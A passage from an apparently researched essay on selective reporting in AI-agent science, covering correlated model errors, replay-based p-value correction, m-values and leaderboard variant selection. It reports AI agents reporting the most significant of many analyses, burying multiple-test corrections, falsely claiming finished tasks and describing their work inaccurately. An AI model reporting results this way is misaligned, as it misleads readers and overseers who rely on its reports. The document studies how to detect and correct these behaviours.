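| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Different small models (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Repeated answers from one small model (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 30 | about 0.92 | 1.1 |

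The illustrative value of 0.5 is therefore realistic for strong models. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong. Human annotators also shared errors, but less so, with a corresponding value of 5.8, compared with 2.2 for the models.

Using a model from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, but both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Leading models had little in common with small open ones, and adding five of these to a panel of six leading models raised its worth from 1.9 independent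 checkers to 3.8. However, the three leading models in the table gave better majority verdicts than this mixed panel (93.3% correct against 91.5%). The formula measures how much information the checkers duplicate, not how accurate they are, so adding weaker models can improve a panel's score while making its verdicts worse.

None of these tasks was a replication. A panel of judges looks at the same evidence, whereas a replicator produces new evidence. If an agent published the best of 40 random seeds, a copy of the same model could expose this by running new seeds and reporting all of them, because which seeds get lucky doesn't depend on the model's blind spots. The copy would be much less likely to notice that the test questions don't measure what the paper says they do. Low independence is therefore a smaller problem for catching lucky results than for catching bad methods, provided the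 replicator doesn't select its own runs.

Ding and colleagues warn that automated graders can also share an agent's blind spots. They favour hidden checks written by people and applied to papers that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

### Claims that come with attempts to refute them

Replicators would have less to do if agents tried harder to disprove their own results first. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak propose that every claim based on an agent's analysis of existing data should come with attempts to refute it. The agent would suggest other explanations, then run the checks most likely to overturn the conclusion if it came from a biased sample, a poor measurement or an arbitrary choice of method. Journals would ask for a runnable copy of the analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to attack the main claim. Researchers have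 long valued such checks but have rarely had time for them. Leaving them out is harder to excuse when an agent can run them with little effort.

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same data from a US health survey. They told agent A to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and agent B to find no relationship. Agent A reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 27, for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre (p = 0.0006). Agent B found no significant relationship (p = 0.855).

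The two results conflict less than they seem to. Agent B gave its estimate per nanomole. Converted to agent A's units, it is an increase of 0.005 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.050 to +0.060. Agent A's estimate lies inside that interval, and both agents found at most a tiny effect. Much of the difference also came from their instructions, which were for agent A to weight the survey properly and adjust for factors such as income and smoking, and for agent B to ignore the survey's design and adjust for little more than age and sex. Even so, a reader who saw only one report would not know that the other headline result was possible. Under the proposed standard, each report would have to include something like the other's analysis.

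Refutation attempts can also be selective. An agent could choose checks its claim is bound to pass, or run ten and mention only the seven it passed. Having someone else choose the checks, and recording all of them in the run log, would be safer. A different model or a person would also be more likely to think of an objection the first agent missed.

Even a complete set of such checks only reanalyses old data. Fa and Culjak contrast this with programming, where an agent can run its code against tests and discard whatever fails. An agent that keeps reanalysing one medical dataset mostly finds more explanations that fit it. In the vitamin D survey, for example, depression might lead people to spend less time outdoors and so lower their vitamin D. The survey measured each person only once, so no statistical model can establish whether the depression or the low vitamin D came first. A trial that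 gave some people vitamin D and others a placebo could test whether the vitamin affects symptoms.

In machine learning, experiments are computations, so an agent can make new measurements by training another model. Fa and Culjak expect automated laboratories to give agents similar freedom in parts of biology. But a trial of vitamin D for depression would still need volunteers and months of waiting, no matter how many agents could analyse it.

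## Rerunning the agent itself to measure its selection

When an agent has analysed old data and nobody can collect more, its operator can still reset the agent, change the data slightly and see whether it makes the same choices. This procedure, known as replay, would be impossible with a human scientist, who cannot forget a result after seeing it. A language model keeps no memory between sessions unless its software supplies one, so every replay can start from the same point as the first run.

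Suppose an agent studies whether a higher minimum wage affected employment. It could look at teenagers or adults, and it reports a significant effect on teenagers. A reader would want to know whether it would still have reported on teenagers if the effect on them had not been significant. *Inference after coding agents*, by the economists Florian Gunsilius, David Van Dijcke and Kaspar Wüthrich, estimates this by replaying the agent and corrects the p-value accordingly.

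### From replays to a corrected p-value

The method has five steps:

1. The agent receives a fixed prompt and the full dataset. It chooses an analysis, reports a p-value and saves a program that repeats only that analysis.
2. Software draws random subsamples of the data and runs the saved program on each. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is at least as small as the one the agent reported. This step is cheap, because choosing an analysis took the agent up to 157,000 times as long as running it.
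3. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, each analyse one subsample. Some of these subsamples are favourable and others are not.
4. Each copy describes the analysis it settled on. It then reads the original agent's description and judges whether the two specify the same statistical model and hypothesis, ignoring differences in wording or code.
5. The researchers calculate the selection multiplier, which is how often the agent picks the original analysis on favourable subsamples divided by how often it picks it overall.

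The copies must receive data that look genuine, so the software never draws the same person or restaurant twice. An agent might notice duplicates and react to them. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation did not match the data and spent time trying to reconcile the two. The researchers now update the documented sample size for every replay.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability. If there is no effect, a valid test gives a p-value of u or less with probability u. But readers see the result only if the agent picked that analysis, so they need the probability of such a p-value among the datasets on which the agent picks it:

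Pr(p ≤ u | picked) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(picked | p ≤ u) / Pr(picked)

The first term on the right is u, and the rest is the selection multiplier, λ. Setting u to the reported p-value gives

corrected p = reported p × λ

If the agent picks the analysis regardless of the result, λ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. If it picks the analysis twice as often when the result is favourable, the p-value doubles.

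The overall frequency needs a weighted average, because the researchers replay the agent on far more favourable subsamples than chance would supply. If a₁ is the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent picks the analysis, and a₀ is the share of the others, then

Pr(picked) = u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀

In one application, an agent reported p = 0.0123. It picked the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). Dividing the favourable frequency by the weighted overall frequency, about 6.5%, gives a multiplier of 2.42. The corrected p-value is therefore about 0.030, which is still significant. With the same multiplier, a reported p-value of 0.03 would become about 0.073, which is not significant.

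### Searching data that contain no effects

To see how much agents select, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a randomised trial of an employment-support programme with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, at two follow-up dates, and the programme affected none of them. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. They encouraged the agent to explore, but also asked it to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

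All four agents reported a significant result in most of their usable reports: GPT-6-Luna in 98%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. The request probably explains part of this, since the agents that Liu asked only whether a forecast beat the historical average reported false successes 16% to 44% of the time. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) also ran agents on versions of benchmark datasets with the effects removed. When those agents answered "yes", it was usually because they had misunderstood statistical significance, or had tried several models and relied on the most significant one.

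The researchers tested the replay correction only with Luna. They used the simulated trial and data from three published economics experiments, in which they shuffled the treatment labels or invented a treatment. They then gave the simulated programme a real effect on employment to see how often the correction would discard a true finding. A result counted as significant after correction only if the upper confidence bound for the corrected p-value was below 0.05.

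| Data | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Three real datasets, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

The correction brought false positives close to the intended 5%. However, the first row includes only five false positives in 99 datasets, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

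Individual corrections were also imprecise. In the simulated trial without an effect, Luna picked its original analysis again on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. Each analysis had 400 replays on unfavourable subsamples, which at that rate gives about one match, so one more match could halve the estimated multiplier. In 19 of the 99 datasets, no replay chose the original analysis, and the method treated the result as not significant.

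The correction makes a real effect harder to detect. The corrected result would have detected the smaller effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment chosen in advance. Running the agent's chosen analysis on a new sample of the same size would have detected it 67.9% of the time, so a new sample is better than replay when one is available.

Those same programs gave false positives on only 4.1% to 5.9% of new datasets without an effect. The analyses were sound, and the false positives came from how the agents chose among them. A reviewer who examined one analysis would therefore have found nothing wrong with it.

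### Immigration and minimum wages

The multiplier of 2.42 comes from a study of whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Luna received survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries, and a group that favours more open immigration asked it to lead with the most compelling finding. Luna ran the same regression on six measures of support for welfare. All six estimates were negative, and Luna reported the one on support for the unemployed because it was the clearest.

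The result was unwelcome to the group that had asked for it, so Luna wasn't trying to please its client. It also tried to restrain itself by choosing the six measures at the start, and it described its look at the other five as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But the replays showed that its choice depended on the results. An agent's stated intentions and the direction of its finding are therefore not reliable signs that it hasn't selected measures by their results.

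The second application used data from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Gunsilius and colleagues prompted Luna for the most statistically compelling finding among defensible analyses, and it reported that the wage increase had added about three employees per restaurant. They then reran Luna and three stronger agents about 3,000 times each on subsamples of 150 restaurants.

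| Agent | Reported p-value | Picked again, favourable subsamples | Picked again, other subsamples | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 |

Sonnet reported the weakest p-value of the four but had the strongest after correction, because it chose almost the same analysis every time. Even Luna's corrected result is doubtful, since its upper confidence bound is 0.052.

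In Luna's replays, the agents could measure employment as full-time staff, as all staff or in several other ways, and could adjust for the restaurant chain or not. They chose each of these options at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result. An AI reviewer judged 98.5% of the resulting analyses methodologically sound.

Sonnet did not lead with the most compelling result in 97% of its replays. On the full data, it wrote that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence. It also mentioned Card and Krueger in 18.7% of replays, so it might have been repeating an analysis it had memorized. When the researchers disguised the data and reran the test, the multiplier was 1.01. But the same model reported significant findings on 74% of the datasets with no effects. So an agent's restraint on one task is poor evidence of its restraint on the next,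 and each important result would need its own replays.

### Why agents' own corrections fall short

Agents often correct for multiple tests without being asked. On the data with no effects, Sol, Sonnet and Opus applied some correction to nearly all of their significant findings, and Luna to 58%. But a reader who skims the reports would usually miss the corrections. The agents always returned an uncorrected p-value as their main result, and only 7% to 25% of the reports, depending on the agent, gave the corrected value in the opening.

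A more basic problem is that an agent counts only the tests it happened to run. Ordinary corrections for multiple tests assume a list fixed in advance that includes every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had come out differently. An agent that finds a striking result on its sixth attempt may stop there, although it would have tried a hundred more if the sixth had also been dull.

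In its original run on the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 analyses and applied Holm's correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On the subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and between a quarter and a third of its replays chose an analysis outside the original 26. Correcting for those 26 therefore did not guarantee a valid test, even though it eliminated the finding. Replay gave a p-value of 0.053, because it adjusts only for how much Sol's choice of analysis depended on the data.

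Even a list fixed in advance protects readers only on average over the analyses an agent might report. Correcting for 26 tests may be far too harsh on an analysis the agent would have chosen anyway, but it may be too lenient on one the agent picks rarely, and almost only when the result is significant, because the multiplier for such an analysis can exceed 26.

The agents were also inconsistent in how they corrected for multiple tests. In 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. With Sol's approach, 30 of the 49 findings were significant. The researchers also compared each p-value with those Sol had reported for the same analysis on data with no effects. By this standard, 39 findings were significant, including all 30 that were significant with Sol's approach.

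### How extreme a result is among possible analyses

Another method is to give the same data to different analysts. Human teams often disagree, and so do AI agents. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that the agents in Bertran, Fogliato and Wu's *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) differed about as much as human teams had, even when their analyses were sound. A reader who sees only one analysis cannot tell whether it is typical of what competent analysts would find.

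Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measure this with the m-value, short for multiverse value. For a reported result t, it is

m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(result ≤ t) and Pr(result ≥ t)

where the probabilities refer to sound analyses of the same data and question. If 2% of those analyses gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, m would be 0.04. A small m-value means that few other analyses would have produced such an extreme result.

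Estimating it requires a large collection of analyses, including those nobody would normally report. The researchers build one with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. They applied it to the question of immigration and welfare as follows:

1. They wrote three personas for the agent: a scientist who favoured tougher immigration laws, one who favoured looser laws, and one with no stated view. No persona included an instruction to reach a particular result.
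2. They ran the agent 20 times with each persona. Each run had ten rounds of ten analyses, and the agent could look back at earlier results before planning the next round.
3. They logged all of the roughly 6,000 analyses, instead of only the 60 that the agents chose as their final results.
4. They had other agents repair the analyses and review them for serious errors, which left 4,392.

The whole collection cost about $100. It covered the same question that human research teams had studied in an earlier project, so the researchers could compare it with 897 analyses from 42 teams that had stated a view on immigration. If the teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Of the significant results, 40% of the teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

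Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting by the human teams, but other explanations could account for some of the excess. The agents' analyses had to pass a methodological review to enter the comparison, and the researchers did not screen the human analyses in the same way. About a fifth of the human analyses also used types of statistical model that the agents never tried.

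The middle 95% of the agents' analyses had Z scores from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of the same data could support either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The personas influenced which of these an agent reported. Estimates from agents with opposing personas differed by 72% as much as those from human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap between the personas remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship.

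The logs show that agents with opposing personas got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and the gap widened further when they chose a final result. When simple regressions gave negative estimates, an agent with the anti-immigration persona took them as evidence, while one with the pro-immigration persona suspected a flaw and added controls.

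### One finding, two verdicts

| | Selection multiplier | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The agent and its prompt | The data |
| Varied | The data | The persona and the analysis |
| Shows | Whether the agent's choice depended on a favourable result | Whether other analyses would give a similar result |
| Produces | A corrected p-value | The result's position among possible analyses |

The two methods can give different results. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value for Luna's finding on immigration, using 811 analyses from 60 new runs. About 12% of these had results at least as negative as Luna's, which gives an m-value of 0.23. By that measure the finding was ordinary, although replay showed clear selection.

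Both verdicts can be right because the two methods detect different problems. Every analysis uses the same data, so if the dataset leans negative by chance, most sensible analyses will give negative results and the m-value will not reveal the fluke. Replay would not reveal an eccentric analysis that the agent ran every time. The multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would stay the same, even if nobody else could get that result. Reporting a corrected p-value with an m-value would therefore give readers more information than either alone.

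The m-value also depends on which agents do the sampling. Adding more agents with an extreme persona would make extreme results look more typical, even with the same data and reported result. The agents in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* varied seven kinds of choice that the researchers had specified, such as the outcome and the control variables. *ForkSCOPE* points out that a fixed list can miss decisions that matter. When Bertran and colleagues let agents work more freely, about a third of the 1,120 choices they recovered did not fit their list, and one of these changed a conclusion.

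Personas may also be losing their effect on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment after correcting a data file in which some respondents had been matched to the wrong country. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original model, they found nearly the same gap between personas as before. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its persona. Agents that ignore their personas may try a narrower range of analyses, and a result could then look extreme only because the agents running the alternative analyses were so alike.

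### What replay costs and what it cannot correct

The two applications took about 1,000 and 3,000 replays. Each run in the persona experiments cost $1.68 and lasted about 15 minutes, so that many replays would cost roughly $1,700 to $5,000 per finding. This might be reasonable for a result that will influence policy, but not for every result an agent produces. It is not feasible for long experiments. Each InnovationEval project used about $6,000 in processor time, so 1,000 replays of one would cost about $6 million.

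The agent must also pick the original analysis often enough for researchers to measure the frequency. A narrow question helps, whereas a request to "find me something interesting" could produce a different analysis in every replay. The method works only when the data consist of independent units, such as people or restaurants, so it does not yet cover time series.

Stable behaviour is harder to check. The replays use subsamples, often a tenth of the data, and the correction assumes that the agent selects about as strongly on these as on the full dataset. But an agent may miss a moderate effect in 200 people that it would detect in 2,000. The estimated multiplier would then be wrong, and running more replays would make it more precise without correcting the error. Replay also needs the same model and software, so outsiders may be unable to run it after a company withdraws the model.

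The calculation assumes that the agent describes its own work accurately, which is generous given how often the papers in *Into the Unknown* did not match their code. For the minimum-wage study, Sol compared the descriptions instead of leaving each copy to judge its own match, but it still relied on what the agents said they had done. Replay also does nothing about a badly designed analysis or faulty data.

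Finally, the correction assumes that the prompt was fixed before anyone saw the results. If a person reads the agent's report, rewords the request and tries again, the choice of prompt also depends on the data, and replaying the last prompt will not account for that. Nor will it account for someone running the agent ten times and keeping a favourite. If the ten corrected results were independent and there was no effect, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Runs on the same data are not independent, so the true chance would probably be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

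In principle, an operator who always kept the smallest of ten p-values could write that rule into the software and rerun the whole routine, using ten times the compute of a single run. Nobody can rerun the choice of a person who reads ten reports and sends out the one they like best.

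## Selective reporting by the people and companies that run agents

Someone who reads ten agents' reports and sends out a favourite is in much the same position as the researchers in the TESS study. An agent's software may log every run, but people decide which projects, logs and papers to release, and their careers, products and investors can give them reasons to be selective. Luo and colleagues warn that unscrupulous researchers now have an incentive to flood peer review with AI-written papers under their own names and pad their CVs with any that are accepted.

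Companies also choose where a result appears. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that the model's 81-page system card, which describes its abilities and risks, does not mention this.

### Announcing only the acceptances

An agent can produce a paper cheaply, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gives this as one reason why an acceptance is weak evidence of how reliably a system does good research. Another reason is that acceptance depends partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the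 accepted papers.

When acceptance depends this much on luck, developers can improve their odds by submitting more papers. If each of a system's papers independently has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success. An announcement that mentioned only the accepted papers would be true, but readers could not tell whether the developer had submitted 20 papers or a single good one.

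*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) discloses more than this. It reports that the team sent three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' cooperation. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which. One manuscript averaged 6.33 out of 10, above the acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand. Readers can therefore see that the system succeeded once in three attempts, at a kind of venue that typically accepts 60% to 80% of submissions. With so few attempts, the result is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

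People had also made selections before submitting anything. The system proposed about 40 ideas, and the team picked three. The system then ran each project several times with different random seeds, writing a full manuscript each time, and the team submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Yamada and colleagues describe this process but do not say how many manuscripts they chose from. If there were five per idea, the three submissions were chosen from 15. The team said it wanted to learn whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would. The disclosure is adequate for that purpose, but readers can't use it to predict the quality of the system's next paper.

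In this case the selection did not favour a positive finding. The workshop welcomed negative results, and the successful paper reported that a new training technique hadn't helped. But when the team examined the code, it found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data, a flaw the reviewers did not list among their criticisms.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The best-documented case of selection by owners involves scores for AI models rather than papers. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, shows visitors two anonymous answers to their prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers were testing many unreleased variants there under code names. A developer could release the variant with the best score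 and leave the other scores unpublished.

Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. They found another 16 from Meta on a leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. They found none from academic laboratories. To work out who owned each variant, they asked the model itself, a method that TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark* calls fallible. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. According to Hemmadi (2025), in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models*, eight of the 13 worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, or for its research arm. Cohere's research arm had to correct the figures for Google after publication.

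To measure the benefit of multiple submissions, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

The identical copies differed only by chance, and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 points is unremarkable. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high. Different variants also differ in how much voters like them, and that part of the winner's lead would remain with more votes. Whether it makes the winner a better model depends on how closely voters' tastes match what users need.

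Llama 4 suggests that a leaderboard score can be a poor match for the released model. Meta took second place on the leaderboard with a version tuned for conversation, then released a different version, which ranked 35th when the podcaster Patel interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the remark but adds that LeCun had almost nothing to do with the project.

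### How the operators and companies replied

The leaderboard's operators, by then a company called LMArena, disputed much of the study. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. Cohere itself had tested nine that year, two to three times as many as companies such as OpenAI and xAI.

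LMArena also disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain, and their paper gives it as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

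That is plausible for the part of the lead that comes from luck, because new votes work like fresh test data. It does not address the complaint that most of the scores are missing. According to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, LMArena said developers cannot choose which score to disclose, since it publishes only the score of the model they release. But a developer who sees the scores before choosing which model to release also chooses, in effect, which score is published. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a footnote to each leading score giving the number of variants tested and their results. LMArena said it made no sense to show scores for models the public could not use.

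TechCrunch asked Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon for comment, and none responded immediately. A Google DeepMind engineer objected that the team behind Gemma, Google's openly available models, had sent only one model, but did not dispute the total of ten.

### What has changed on the leaderboard

The company, now called Arena, has closed some of these gaps. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. In 2025, the company planned to use such a label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. Developers who offer early public access on Arena must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. If it isn't, Arena removes the model until it can retest it, which would deal with a case like Llama 4.

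Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variants they choose. The policy does not require anyone to publish the number of variants or their scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the models added between April and October 2026, but not how many private variants preceded each one. There could be many, since LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

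Arena also earns money from the companies it ranks. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Arena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, and investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. This gives Arena a reason not to impose rules its customers dislike, though it doesn't show that Arena favours them. In October, Arena also introduced a ranking that measures, among other things, how often agents falsely claim to have finished a task. The ranking doesn't cover which variants a developer tested and discarded.

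### Honest agents and selective owners

Suppose a company has agents test 100 changes to a model, none of which works. Honest agents run one planned test of each change at the 5% level. Selective agents try ten independent analyses of each change and report the best. The table shows how many successes a reader would expect to see.

| | Company releases every report | Company releases only successes |
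|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 5 successes in 100 reports | 5 in 5 |
| Selective agents | 40 in 100 | 40 in 40 |

If the agents are honest but the company publishes selectively, an auditor could compare all five published reports with their run logs and find nothing wrong, because each agent reported everything it did. The reader needs to know how many other projects the company ran, and the log of a single project does not contain that number.

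If the company is open but its agents report selectively, the reader has all 100 reports, and 40 of them look successful. With run logs, an analyst could see the ten analyses behind each report and apply a Bonferroni correction, which would leave about five that look successful. Without logs, even an open company cannot supply the number of analyses behind each report and would have to run the projects again. The problem was similar in *Into the Unknown*, where every attempt led to a submission but few of the agents kept adequate records.

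An agent and the people who run it can both select results in the same project. Luo and colleagues found that The AI Scientist v2 relied on test scores to choose between experiments, and the team that built it then chose between its finished manuscripts.

### Counts, deposits and audits

The simplest rule an outside body could impose is to require disclosure of the number of attempts. Singh and colleagues proposed that the Arena leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's current policy doesn't require publication of every score or set a fixed limit. A conference could ask how many manuscripts the same system had submitted and how many finished manuscripts the authors had chosen from. Yamada and colleagues call for shared norms on disclosure and say that every AI-generated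 paper should carry a label, but a label alone would not reveal these numbers.

A leaderboard or conference can verify only the attempts it receives. Singh and colleagues note that scores on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, have a 98.6% correlation with scores on Chatbot Arena. A developer could compare 100 variants on ArenaHard and submit only the winner to Chatbot Arena. The leaderboard would then count one attempt, even though the developer had selected that variant for doing well on this kind of test. Luck in the public votes would not inflate the winner's score, because the developer would have chosen it before those votes were cast.

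Depositing logs with a third party could cover this earlier work. Luo and colleagues propose that journals and conferences require logs and code, but that would apply only to submitted papers. To reveal abandoned projects, the agent's software would have to notify an outside body whenever a project starts. That body could publish the number of projects and keep the logs sealed, or hold only a hash of each log, which would show whether anyone had later altered the log. The public register of hypotheses proposed by Bisht and colleagues would do part of this job, as would the independent authority proposed by Ning and colleagues.

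Auditors could also inspect an owner's records directly. Without such access, the researchers in the leaderboard study had to collect about 5,800 battles from the website and ask anonymous models who had developed them. The operators could have counted the variants from their own records. Arena now publishes its ranking software and some of its data, which helps outsiders check the published scores, but the results of private tests still go only to the developer.

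### Secrecy, security and cost

Run logs can reveal a company's or research team's unpublished methods. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* released most of its material but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one of its two projects because the human study was still unpublished. Singh and colleagues accept that developers may need anonymity before a release. Both reasons are temporary, so a rule could allow delayed disclosure. LMArena's objection to publishing scores for unavailable models does not justify hiding how many models a developer tested.

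Security is a harder problem. An agent's log may contain passwords, personal data or details of a software vulnerability, and an archive of many companies' logs would attract thieves. Companies could avoid creating such an archive by keeping their own logs and depositing only hashes. But a hash cannot restore a log that its owner has deleted, so auditors would need some penalty for missing files.

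The amount of work involved depends on what the rule requires. Yamada and colleagues could have submitted all their manuscripts instead of choosing between them, but reviewers would have had to read the extra papers. Reporting the number of manuscripts would have taken one sentence. Arena already has the private scores, and the software that launches agents can count the launches.

Disclosing every submission can put an agent's owner at a disadvantage when competitors don't do the same. An announcement of one acceptance from three submissions looks less impressive than one that mentions only the acceptance, even though it gives readers more information. A conference or leaderboard could remove that disadvantage by requiring everyone to report the same numbers.
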